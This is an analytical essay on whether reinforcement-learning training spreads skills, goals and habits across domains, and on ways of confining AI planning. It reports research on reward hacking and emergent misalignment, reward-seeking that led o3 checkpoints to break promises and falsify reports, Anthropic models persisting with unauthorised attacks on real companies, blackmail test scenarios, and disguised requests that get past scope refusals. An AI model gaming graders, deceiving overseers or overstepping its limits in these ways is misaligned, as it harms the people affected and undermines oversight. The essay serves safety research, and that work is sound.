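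Patel called this an open empirical question and doubted that it would work as well as the laboratories hope. It is easy to check whether a model using a computer through its screen has completed a task such as ordering an item, yet models had improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding. Patel's explanation was that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but a real online shop will block a thousand agents practising the same purchase, and imitation websites take a lot of work to build. Nobody can replay an election or the founding of a company.

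The slow progress in computer use is some evidence that transfer from coding is limited, since strong transfer would make the shortage of practice environments matter less. But Patel also mentions other causes, including that models see much less good visual material in pretraining and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

Patel also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long inputs if they have trained only on short ones. Patel asks how an agent that can't generalise from short to long tasks could go from office exercises to running a business, but concedes that this may read too much into the remark. The remark is about input length, so it is weak evidence about transfer between subjects.

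Developers' spending suggests that they do not rely on transfer alone. Redwood Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, attributed a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to companies acquiring better training environments. But this shows only that direct practice helps more than transfer, or sooner. A company that expected strong transfer would still buy environments, because it would need a great variety of them to produce that transfer.

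In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said that reinforcement learning already produces generalisation in practice. Millidge thought it possible but unlikely that AI would stay excellent at everything with a benchmark or an environment and be held back everywhere else. Transfer can be common even if the largest jumps in ability come from direct training, so the two sides are closer than they may seem.

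Language models on their own are weak at combining familiar skills to solve new problems. According to *RLM Code*, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued in July 2026 that generalisation can come partly from a model's harness, not only from training a larger model on more tasks and longer inputs. The harness can help by controlling how the model divides up a problem and stores intermediate results. In their set-up, the model splits a long task into smaller calls to a language model and combines the answers, so an unfamiliar task can resemble one it has practised. They report that a model trained this way on short tasks coped with tasks 8 to 32 times as long.

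A strategy that transfers so easily might also transfer to tasks it does not suit. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) found that the trained model never used the wrong way of combining answers more often than the base model did. One accuracy result seemed to show harm, but its size changed with the random seed. If Zhang and Khattab are right, a developer could widen an agent's range after training just by changing the harness, so testing the model only in its original harness would underestimate what it can do in others.

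In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. The gap could grow even with positive transfer, because open-ended performance may also be improving, but more slowly. If the gap persisted as the laboratories added more environments, and more varied ones, that would count against their bet.

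### Patel's change of forecast

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has progressed more on well-defined problems than on new theories, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training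 cheaper or models better, which it can measure. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields should therefore be very useful in AI research.

Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up this research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

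This forecast depends on AI becoming very good at one more checkable domain, AI research, and then using that skill to build more general successors. It does not require practice in mathematics or code to make a model good at everything. Later that month, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still called current models narrow, because GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't take over a video editor's job.

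Patel adds that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and that such models are now useful in many domains. Some of that usefulness may come from transfer, but some comes from researchers applying the same training method to new tasks. The method can work in many domains even if a model trained only on mathematics learns nothing about law.

### Why frontier models are poor tests of single-domain transfer

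Even if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is correct, the model is not an example of transfer from one domain, because code, reasoning and autonomy all improved together and Anthropic does not say which tasks improved them. An experiment on transfer needs a target domain that the training left out, and outsiders cannot identify one when the developer keeps the training data secret. It also needs a base model for comparison. Opus 4.6 is only a predecessor, so differences in size, pretraining or later training could have contributed to the gain.

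Adding one narrow round of training to a large open model avoids most of these problems. Mehta and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.7 Code.

Weaknesses in frontier models are better evidence about transfer than strengths are, because a strength may come from undisclosed training in that domain. If a model trained on a huge variety of tasks is still poor at a particular kind of work, transfer from its other training has evidently not been enough, unless the obstacle is something simpler, such as being unable to process video. But the weakness may not last, because the developer can build an environment for that work and train the next model in it.

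## Whether goals and habits spread along with skill

An agent may be able to plan in a domain without having goals of its own there. Suppose an AI assistant trained with reinforcement learning on office tasks also becomes better at programming. It might program only when someone asks, and stop once it has met the request. Or training might have given it a goal that it pursues in every domain, such as getting a high score. Better programming performance is consistent with either possibility, so showing that goals spread requires separate evidence.

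In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which an agent learned a skill but not the intended goal. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right also led to the coin, the difference did not show in its score.

In the forum note *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) writes that rewarding a behaviour improves the skill behind it and strengthens the motivation that produced it. The two can spread separately, each according to how similar other domains are to the training domain, so skill could spread further than motivation, or the reverse. The similarity that matters may not be the obvious one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training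 sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features affect how goals generalise.

Useful working habits, such as checking a local fix against the original request, seem to have carried over from office work to software. Several recent studies examine whether unwelcome habits also carry over.

### Cheating in training and misbehaviour elsewhere

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on the company's own training tasks also misbehaved more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds.

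Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A model that has learned to pass a check in ways that work against the person who wrote it could do the same in tasks other than coding.

If that is the cause, a developer could weaken the effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the check is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but the cheating that training rewards no longer goes against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

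An outside team at AISI followed up the Anthropic study and found a weaker effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports low rates of misbehaviour on every test except one, called Frame Colleague. A prompt asking the model to hack produced the highest average rate, which seems to contradict the Anthropic result on inoculation. Golechha and colleagues agreed that, with such low rates and wide error bars, the experiment is weak evidence about inoculation either way. Cheating can evidently lead to wider misbehaviour, but how much probably depends on the model, the training tasks and the tests.

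### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a more specific disposition, reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because graders usually reward what users and developers want, and in those cases a model that aims to help the user behaves the same way as one that aims for a high score.

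The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents according to which the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure is

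gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the same style when users prefer it)

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The researchers averaged log-odds rather than plain rates across tests, so that changes would still show up in styles a model already used almost always or almost never.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model, for example, chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

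To validate the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's lean toward the grader.

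They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run that had included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs of authorities without the grader changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. However, on two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase in siding with the grader was small and the evidence was mixed.

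A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
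| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time, so reading that the grader rewarded completion did little to make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect and made it keep the promise. The same pattern appeared in a test where the agent could succeed by falsifying a report. A model's honesty in an evaluation could therefore depend on its guess about what the evaluator is checking.

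This is good evidence that a disposition can grow during reinforcement learning without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that the disposition spreads to other domains. Most of the tests involved programming, and the promise test resembled scenarios in the invented documents. Comparing stages of one run also cannot show which training tasks produced the change. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They note that a model might reason about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training but rely on other cues in ordinary conversation. If so, the aim would spread less far from its training domain than the skill does.

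Højmark and colleagues found some spread within programming when they tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on tests. On a style choice unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Learning to cheat apparently strengthened a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences, though far more in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5.

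### How training spreads traits it does not reward

When the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, later generations also had floppy ears and curled tails. Training can have similar side effects, because it reinforces whole attempts, including any habits that happen to accompany success.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about misaligned traits with measurements that people on different sides can test.

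A closely related framework makes the mathematics easy to follow. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any general property that one can score in a prompt and the model's answer to it, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Let *s* be the score of an answer, and let the trait level *T* be the average of *s* over the answers the model gives. Let *ω* be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. If the score depends only on the text, then

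change in *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) = mean(*ω* × *s*) − mean(*ω*) × mean(*s*)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score itself changes during training, as can happen when the trait is a pattern measured inside the network.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at programming tasks and reasons about the grader in 20 of them. Fourteen of those 20 succeed, as do 36 of the other 80. An update then multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.1 and every failed one by 0.9.

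| Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the grader, succeeds | 14 | 15.4 |
| Reasons about the grader, fails | 6 | 5.4 |
| Does not, succeeds | 36 | 39.6 |
| Does not, fails | 44 | 39.6 |
| Total with the trait | 20 | 20.8 |

The mean of *ω* is 1, the mean of *s* is 0.2 and the mean of their product is 0.208, so the covariance is 0.008 and the trait level rises by 0.8 percentage points. The reward depended only on success, and the calculation is the same whether reasoning about the grader caused the successes or merely accompanied them. If half the attempts in each group had succeeded, the trait level would not have changed.

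If training only reweighted these 100 attempts until just the successful ones remained, the trait would level off at 28%, its share of the successful attempts (14 out of 50). In real models the trait can rise above that level, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights and a habit reinforced on one question can carry over to others.

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, and models trained without hints, did not become more responsive to hints.

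The threshold makes sense if the arithmetic was hard for the model. The example question has four options, so a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, while one that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. More importantly, following a wrong hint never earned a reward. The model learned to follow hints on questions where they helped, then also followed them on questions where they did harm.

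In each condition, the covariance formula matched the final change to within about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means always switching to the hinted answer. This close agreement is expected, because the formula must hold if its terms are measured accurately. Computing *ω* also requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore present the equation as a way to account for changes, not to predict them.

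This limit is important for transfer because no answer earns a reward in a domain that training never touched, so *ω* there depends entirely on how updates from the training domain carry over. The formula can describe a trait's spread from code to law after it has happened, but predicting it would require a theory of what the two domains have in common, which the strategy-selection theory is meant to provide.

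### Varied training and narrow training

Based on its framework, Apollo Research also expects more varied training with the same amount of compute to favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A small calculation shows why this might be so. Suppose a model's ordinary way of working has a weight of 1, a trick that works in one environment has a weight of 0.2, and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has a weight of 0.01. Suppose also that training is limited to 100 updates, and that each update favouring a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.05.

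In a single environment, all 100 updates reinforce both the trick and the general strategy. Each weight is multiplied by about 131, so the trick remains 20 times as common as the general strategy. If the 100 updates are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets only ten updates and its weight grows from 0.2 to 0.33. The general strategy still benefits from all 100, so its weight grows from 0.01 to 1.3, making it about four times as common as the trick in each environment.

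*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of this process and reaches a similar hypothesis. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The calculation assumes that the general strategy's gains carry over fully from one environment to another. If an AI model learns to think about graders separately in each environment, the advantage disappears.

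The prediction is mildly encouraging for narrow training. An agent that practises in one domain may learn tricks and routines that only work there, and these should have little effect in other domains. One agent's apparent dependence on BabyAI's list of available actions would be an example, although this habit made the agent worse at shopping.

But in the calculation, narrow training multiplied the weight of the general strategy by as much as varied training did, although the trick's weight stayed larger. The general strategy could become dominant in a new domain where the trick is useless. A real training run would probably strengthen the general strategy less than this, because once a trick solved nearly every task, few groups of attempts would still contribute to the update.

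A second complication is that one domain can contain many environments. Software engineering includes thousands of repositories, several programming languages and many kinds of test. An agent trained only on software may therefore meet enough variety to favour general strategies, even though a developer would call the training narrow. Developers also want variety because several studies of agents attribute better transfer of skill to it. If the prediction holds, the training that best spreads skill may also be the most likely to produce a goal that spreads with it.

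Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. With techniques such as inoculation prompting, a model that simply wants to do what its developers intended might score almost as well as one with these motivations, which would remove much of the pressure toward them.

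### Continuing a task despite the warning signs

Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the habit of persisting. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

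Anthropic identified two recurring problems. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model disregarded or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. In July, the company had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

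The incident with Claude Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. Researchers edited the evidence about whether the systems were real, then re-ran the model from points in the record. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that being in the middle of a task affected how the model interpreted the evidence.

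Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its environment was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

In all of these incidents, the models pursued the exercise they were given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight. In one incident, the model looked for money to pay for something it needed for the exercise, a small example of the instrumental reasoning that Carlsmith describes. Nothing in the assessment suggests that it sought resources or influence for later use. The incidents are therefore evidence of excessive persistence, not of an aim that the models brought with them.

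They are also poor evidence that reinforcement learning spread the habit. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but these did not become more frequent during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack anything.

A benchmark described in AI Beat's *What RLHF Actually Recruits* tested ten leading models for a related tendency to break rules to reach a goal. Each task could be completed by a permitted route or by a shortcut that broke the rules. The models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the permitted route increased violations more than high stakes or the belief that nobody was watching.

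The benchmark calls this rate "instrumental convergence", but breaking a rule to finish a task is much weaker evidence of it than trying to gain or keep power. Comparing finished models also does not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the models differ in developer, data and safety training. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to start from one model, train some copies on checkable tasks and others on human preferences, and give them all the same opportunities to seek resources or resist correction.

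### Imitation and safety training

Some unwelcome habits come from imitation. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined three traits of a Gemini model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Two of them, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one test scenario, came largely from the model that had generated the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, generating the answers with a different model removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

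Some agents, like the office agent, learn by imitating a teacher before they are trained with reinforcement learning. If researchers compare such an agent with the model from before both stages, they could attribute a bad habit to reinforcement learning when it came from the teacher. Engels and Nanda also call the blackmail scenario "highly contrived", a criticism that applies to many tests of this kind. A model that misbehaves when a scenario leaves it no good option may rarely face such a choice in actual use.

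Good habits can spread as well. The news site gentic.news reports that OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and improved results on 44 of 53 safety benchmarks. Training on health questions alone improved results outside health, including on tests of reward hacking. This health training is closer to a single-domain experiment than the o3 study, and suggests that dispositions learned in one subject can spread to very different ones.

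Safety training could therefore considerably change how goals and habits spread. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to its reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test held out of training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their 30% rate is hard to interpret.

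Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such improvements. A reward-seeking model might respond to safety training by learning what graders reward in those situations while keeping its underlying aim. They cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own method could help show whether safety training had changed a model's aim. If it had, the model should keep its promises even after reading that the grader rewards breaking them.

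## Whether planning can be confined to one domain

A developer who wants an agent to plan only when it writes software could train it only on software. There is a simple argument that this will not be enough:

1. Before the training starts, the model already has broad knowledge of the world.
2. Training in one domain strengthens ways of working that are not specific to it, such as keeping to an objective, checking results and changing course when an action fails.
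3. The model also works in these ways on inputs from other domains.
4. Restricting the training tasks therefore does not restrict planning to those tasks.

The conclusion counts against confined planning, the hope that a broadly competent system will plan only on inputs from its training domain. An earlier step already counts against narrow competence, because a model with broad knowledge may already be good at many kinds of work. Even if all four steps are correct, an agent could still plan without strategic awareness, since none of them concerns power.

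### Broad knowledge before the training

Developers might try to keep a system ignorant of anything that would help it gain power. Carlsmith doubts that current techniques allow this, because training on huge collections of internet text is poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. That text covers how data centres work, who pays for them and how people switch software off. Removing the most sensitive documents may not help much, since a sophisticated system could infer important facts from harmless-looking sources.

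Planning could also arise as a byproduct. A system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally, because planning is useful for many tasks, and its developer might be unable to tell. Several simpler systems could also behave like an agent when combined, even though nobody designed them to. Carlsmith treats these as possibilities but gives more weight to a simpler reason to expect planning systems, that people will want the work they can do.

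In the same discussion, Carlsmith warns against inferring from a task what ability it requires. The fact that people plan when they write complex code or play the strategy game StarCraft doesn't show that a system must plan to do these things well. In Carlsmith's view, such inferences have a poor track record. Similar reasoning might suggest that a squirrel burying nuts has a plan for the winter. A high score on a programming test is therefore weak evidence of planning. Agents provide more direct evidence, because researchers can watch them act, fail and change course.

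In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives a reason to think broad knowledge can be harmless. Good translation may require some knowledge of law, sport, chemistry and human motives, yet a translation system only turns one string of text into another. Drexler expects many other tasks to work this way, but does not say how many.

Broad knowledge alone therefore undermines only the narrowness of a system's competence. Strategic awareness requires both having such knowledge and using it to make plans, and a translator does not use its knowledge that way.

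### Ways of working that carry over

Several experiments support the claim that training strengthens general habits. After training on office work, an agent checked local fixes against the original request when working on a student's timetable and on a computer program. Terminal agents trained on debugging and systems tasks also improved at six other kinds of terminal work.

Other habits did not carry over to new domains. For example, an agent trained on simulated household chores did not recover from failed searches as well as one trained on search. Some habits therefore carry over in some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones will.

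The disagreement partly depends on what makes a language model general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe two possibilities. A model may have learned many separate mechanisms, each for its own task. Developers should then, in principle, be able to keep the ones they want and discard the rest. Or its intelligence may come from a single algorithm, and it could then be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one. If the second possibility is right, training in one domain probably improves something the model uses in every domain.

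Even a thoroughly general habit would not refute any of the three hopes unless the model also used it outside its training domain.

### From a habit to planning elsewhere

The most obvious objection to the claim that these habits operate on other inputs is that training in one domain can make a model forget skills it needs in others. When Meta's researchers trained a small model in one simulated environment at a time, 16 of its 18 scores in other environments fell. This gives some support to the idea that competence is narrow, but much less to the idea that planning is confined to one domain, because an agent can plan less successfully and still plan. Planning would be confined only if it almost completely disappeared outside that domain, and for a reason other than the agent forgetting how to format its actions.

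A higher score doesn't prove that a model is planning, because the gain can come from a change in answer format or from puzzles that never require the model to respond to what happens.

The invoice task from the Nemotron experiments is stronger evidence that planning transfers between domains. An agent trained only on document questions kept searching through services it hadn't seen in training until it found the exchange rates it needed. It seems to have pursued a goal over many steps in a new domain. But the model could already complete some tasks of this kind before this training, so the training probably strengthened an existing ability to plan.

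In all of these experiments, a person supplied the objective. Carlsmith notes that a system can plan when given a task without having any continuing objective when it has no task. An agent that plans in response to a request from outside its domain still shows that its planning isn't confined, but this is less alarming if the agent has no continuing objective. Evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training bears on whether an agent brings aims of its own to a task, but that evidence comes mostly from programming tasks.

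We therefore cannot assume that training a broadly pretrained model on one domain will confine its planning to that domain. The argument does not establish that planning always spreads, and it has little bearing on strategic awareness, because none of the transfer experiments tested whether agents used knowledge about power in their plans.

### Systems without the broad base

AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, lacks the broad knowledge that the argument starts from. Carlsmith counts it as a planner, but its planning is confined to board games because its inputs and its model of the world are. It cannot receive a request about warehouses, and it would have no knowledge to plan with if it could. Carlsmith says self-driving cars also plan, but doubts that they have strategic awareness. Evidence from language models is of little use for understanding either kind of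 system.

Drexler proposes building advanced AI largely out of specialised services. One system might design a component, another test the design, and a third predict whether people would approve of it. Developers could still use general learning to create these services. Drexler suggests transferring skills from a broadly trained system to a compact one that lacks the knowledge and goals of a dangerous agent.

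Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a task narrows it, because abilities the task does not need use up money and computing power. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and in his view an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. This argument holds only if developers spend extra on unneeded abilities and can remove them separately. The developer of a pretrained language model has already spent the money and computing power on its general abilities, and the skills for different tasks may share the same weights. Today's general models can both translate and plan a route.

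Richard Ngo (2020) distinguished two routes to advanced AI. Developers can train a system separately for each job (the task-based route) or train it broadly first, so that it can take on new jobs with little or no specific practice (the generalisation-based route). Drawing on this distinction, Carlsmith suggests that jobs such as running a company or designing a railway system may offer too little data for direct training, which would push developers towards general systems. A well-coordinated set of specialised systems may also act like a general agent.

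Modern coding agents combine both routes, with broad pretraining followed by extensive practice on one kind of work. This practice makes them look like Drexler's specialists, but pretraining gives them the knowledge that AlphaZero lacks.

Michaud and colleagues ran a simple test, using small networks, of whether a developer could skip the first stage. Each network received a string of ones and zeros and had to classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. The hard task involved 16 positions, divided into four groups of four. When the networks also trained on each group separately, 27 out of 40 learned the hard task. When they trained only on the hard task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

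Some narrow skills may therefore be much easier to learn as part of broader training. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a library of text. Programming is probably less like driving, since a coding agent has to understand ordinary-language requests about whatever the software is for.

That breadth also makes "software" an unclear boundary. A program that schedules deliveries requires reasoning about warehouses, and a request to automate a political campaign is formally a request for code. Software work also involves computing power, passwords and access rights, so an agent that planned only within software could still have strategic awareness there. AI research has the same problem as a domain. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects a plan to build an expert AI researcher and have it work out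 how to make general AI safe, in the hope that a narrower system would be easier to secure.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also try to confine a general model by teaching it to decline work outside its domain. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to accept mathematics problems and questions about what a described function would return, and decline everything else. Training included six kinds of unwanted task, such as summarising news and continuing stories. The researchers then tested the model on those six and on two it had not seen, question answering and general requests.

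| Method | Wanted tasks wrongly declined | Unwanted tasks declined, familiar kinds | Unwanted tasks declined, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| SFT on refusals | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Separate classifier | 4% | 100% | 93% |

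The system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, worked badly on its own. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined almost all requests of the kinds it had been trained to decline, but it still accepted about half of the new requests. A developer who tested only familiar kinds of request would have missed this. The classifier, which uses the model's internal activity to allow or block an answer, did well on new requests but does not remove the model's abilities.

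Confining a model to one domain is also harder when requests from other domains are disguised. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn language models into 21 single-purpose assistants, including a banking helper and a medical scheduler. They asked each assistant factual questions from other fields, first plainly and then rewritten by another model to look like part of the assistant's job.

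| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The paper's scores imply that large open models missed about 83% of disguised questions on average. The paper gives the figure as 70.72%, but that is the drop in their refusal rate. The best closed models did far better, so broad pretraining does not inevitably lead to weak refusal. But Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-5 also answered an off-topic coding question when it was disguised further.

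Accepting one disguised off-topic question can make a model less likely to refuse plain ones later. After Llama-3.3 accepted a disguised question while acting as a personnel assistant, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100% to 53%. Adding an instruction after each question to return to the system prompt raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85% across all the assistants, but it made Gemma-3 refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

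Some researchers have tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) used it on models that handle images and text, so that they refused queries outside a chosen scope but still answered those inside it. When Lei and colleagues steered a banking assistant, refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 70% to 98%, but refusals of disguised ones only from 0% to 6%.

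These experiments measure whether a model answers questions, so they are only indirect evidence about planning. Refusal also applies to requests, but an agent can choose steps outside its domain while carrying out a request that is clearly within it. In one of the security incidents that Anthropic assessed, a model looked for money to pay for something the exercise required, though nobody had asked it a question about money that it could decline.

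### Penalising change outside the domain

If the worry is that training on code will strengthen planning elsewhere, a developer could penalise the model for changing on anything other than code:

total loss = loss on code + λ × average KL(trained model ‖ base model) on other prompts

If λ, the strength of the penalty, is high enough, the model will behave on those other prompts much as it did before. This would limit transfer, including the spread of any new aims, but it would also preserve whatever planning the base model already did. For example, an agent that planned a conference one time in twenty before training would still do so about as often afterwards.

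Long sessions make the penalty weaker than it looks. The KL divergence of a whole session is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 2 over 20,000 tokens. A session produced by the trained model would then typically be about seven times as probable under that model as under the base model (*e*² ≈ 7.4).

Circuit Breakers, the method that did best on new kinds of request in the Mistral experiment, puts its penalty on the other side of the boundary. It compares the model's internal representation *r* of a prompt before and after training:

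loss on wanted prompts = ‖*r*(after) − *r*(before)‖²

loss on unwanted prompts = max(0, cos(*r*(after), *r*(before)))

The first loss keeps the model's representations of wanted prompts unchanged. The second pushes the representation of an unwanted prompt away from the original until the two are at right angles, which breaks the model's ability to answer that prompt. Unlike a penalty on out-of-domain change, this method could disrupt planning that the base model already did. Yunis and colleagues found that it resisted adversarial prompts better than the other methods, but that small changes in the training settings could greatly alter the result. They did not test it on agents.

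### Limits on tools and permissions

A developer can limit what an agent's plans can achieve without restricting its planning. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor without giving them access to the company's bank account. A coding agent might work in an isolated copy of a repository, with no internet connection, no stored passwords and no ability to release its own changes.

Such limits remain useful if all three hopes fail, but only if the agent cannot get around them. A more capable agent may find ways around them that its developer missed, so Carlsmith argues that controls must improve along with the systems they restrain. The limits can also fail through ordinary mistakes, as when a configuration error left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during security exercises. Coding agents are particularly hard to restrict because their main tool, a terminal, can do almost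 anything the surrounding system permits.

Drexler also recommends withholding information, since a system cannot perform a task that depends on facts it lacks. For a pretrained model, this mostly protects details such as passwords and private records, because general knowledge of how organisations and computers work is already in the weights.

### Whether suppressed abilities return

A model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Brief retraining can test this. If the ability returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the earlier training suppressed it without removing it.

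Michaud and colleagues ran such a test on small networks that had learned two unrelated skills. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one skill, hoping to delete the other. The two skills shared some neurons, and a little further training often brought back some of the unwanted skill, though the result varied a good deal between networks.

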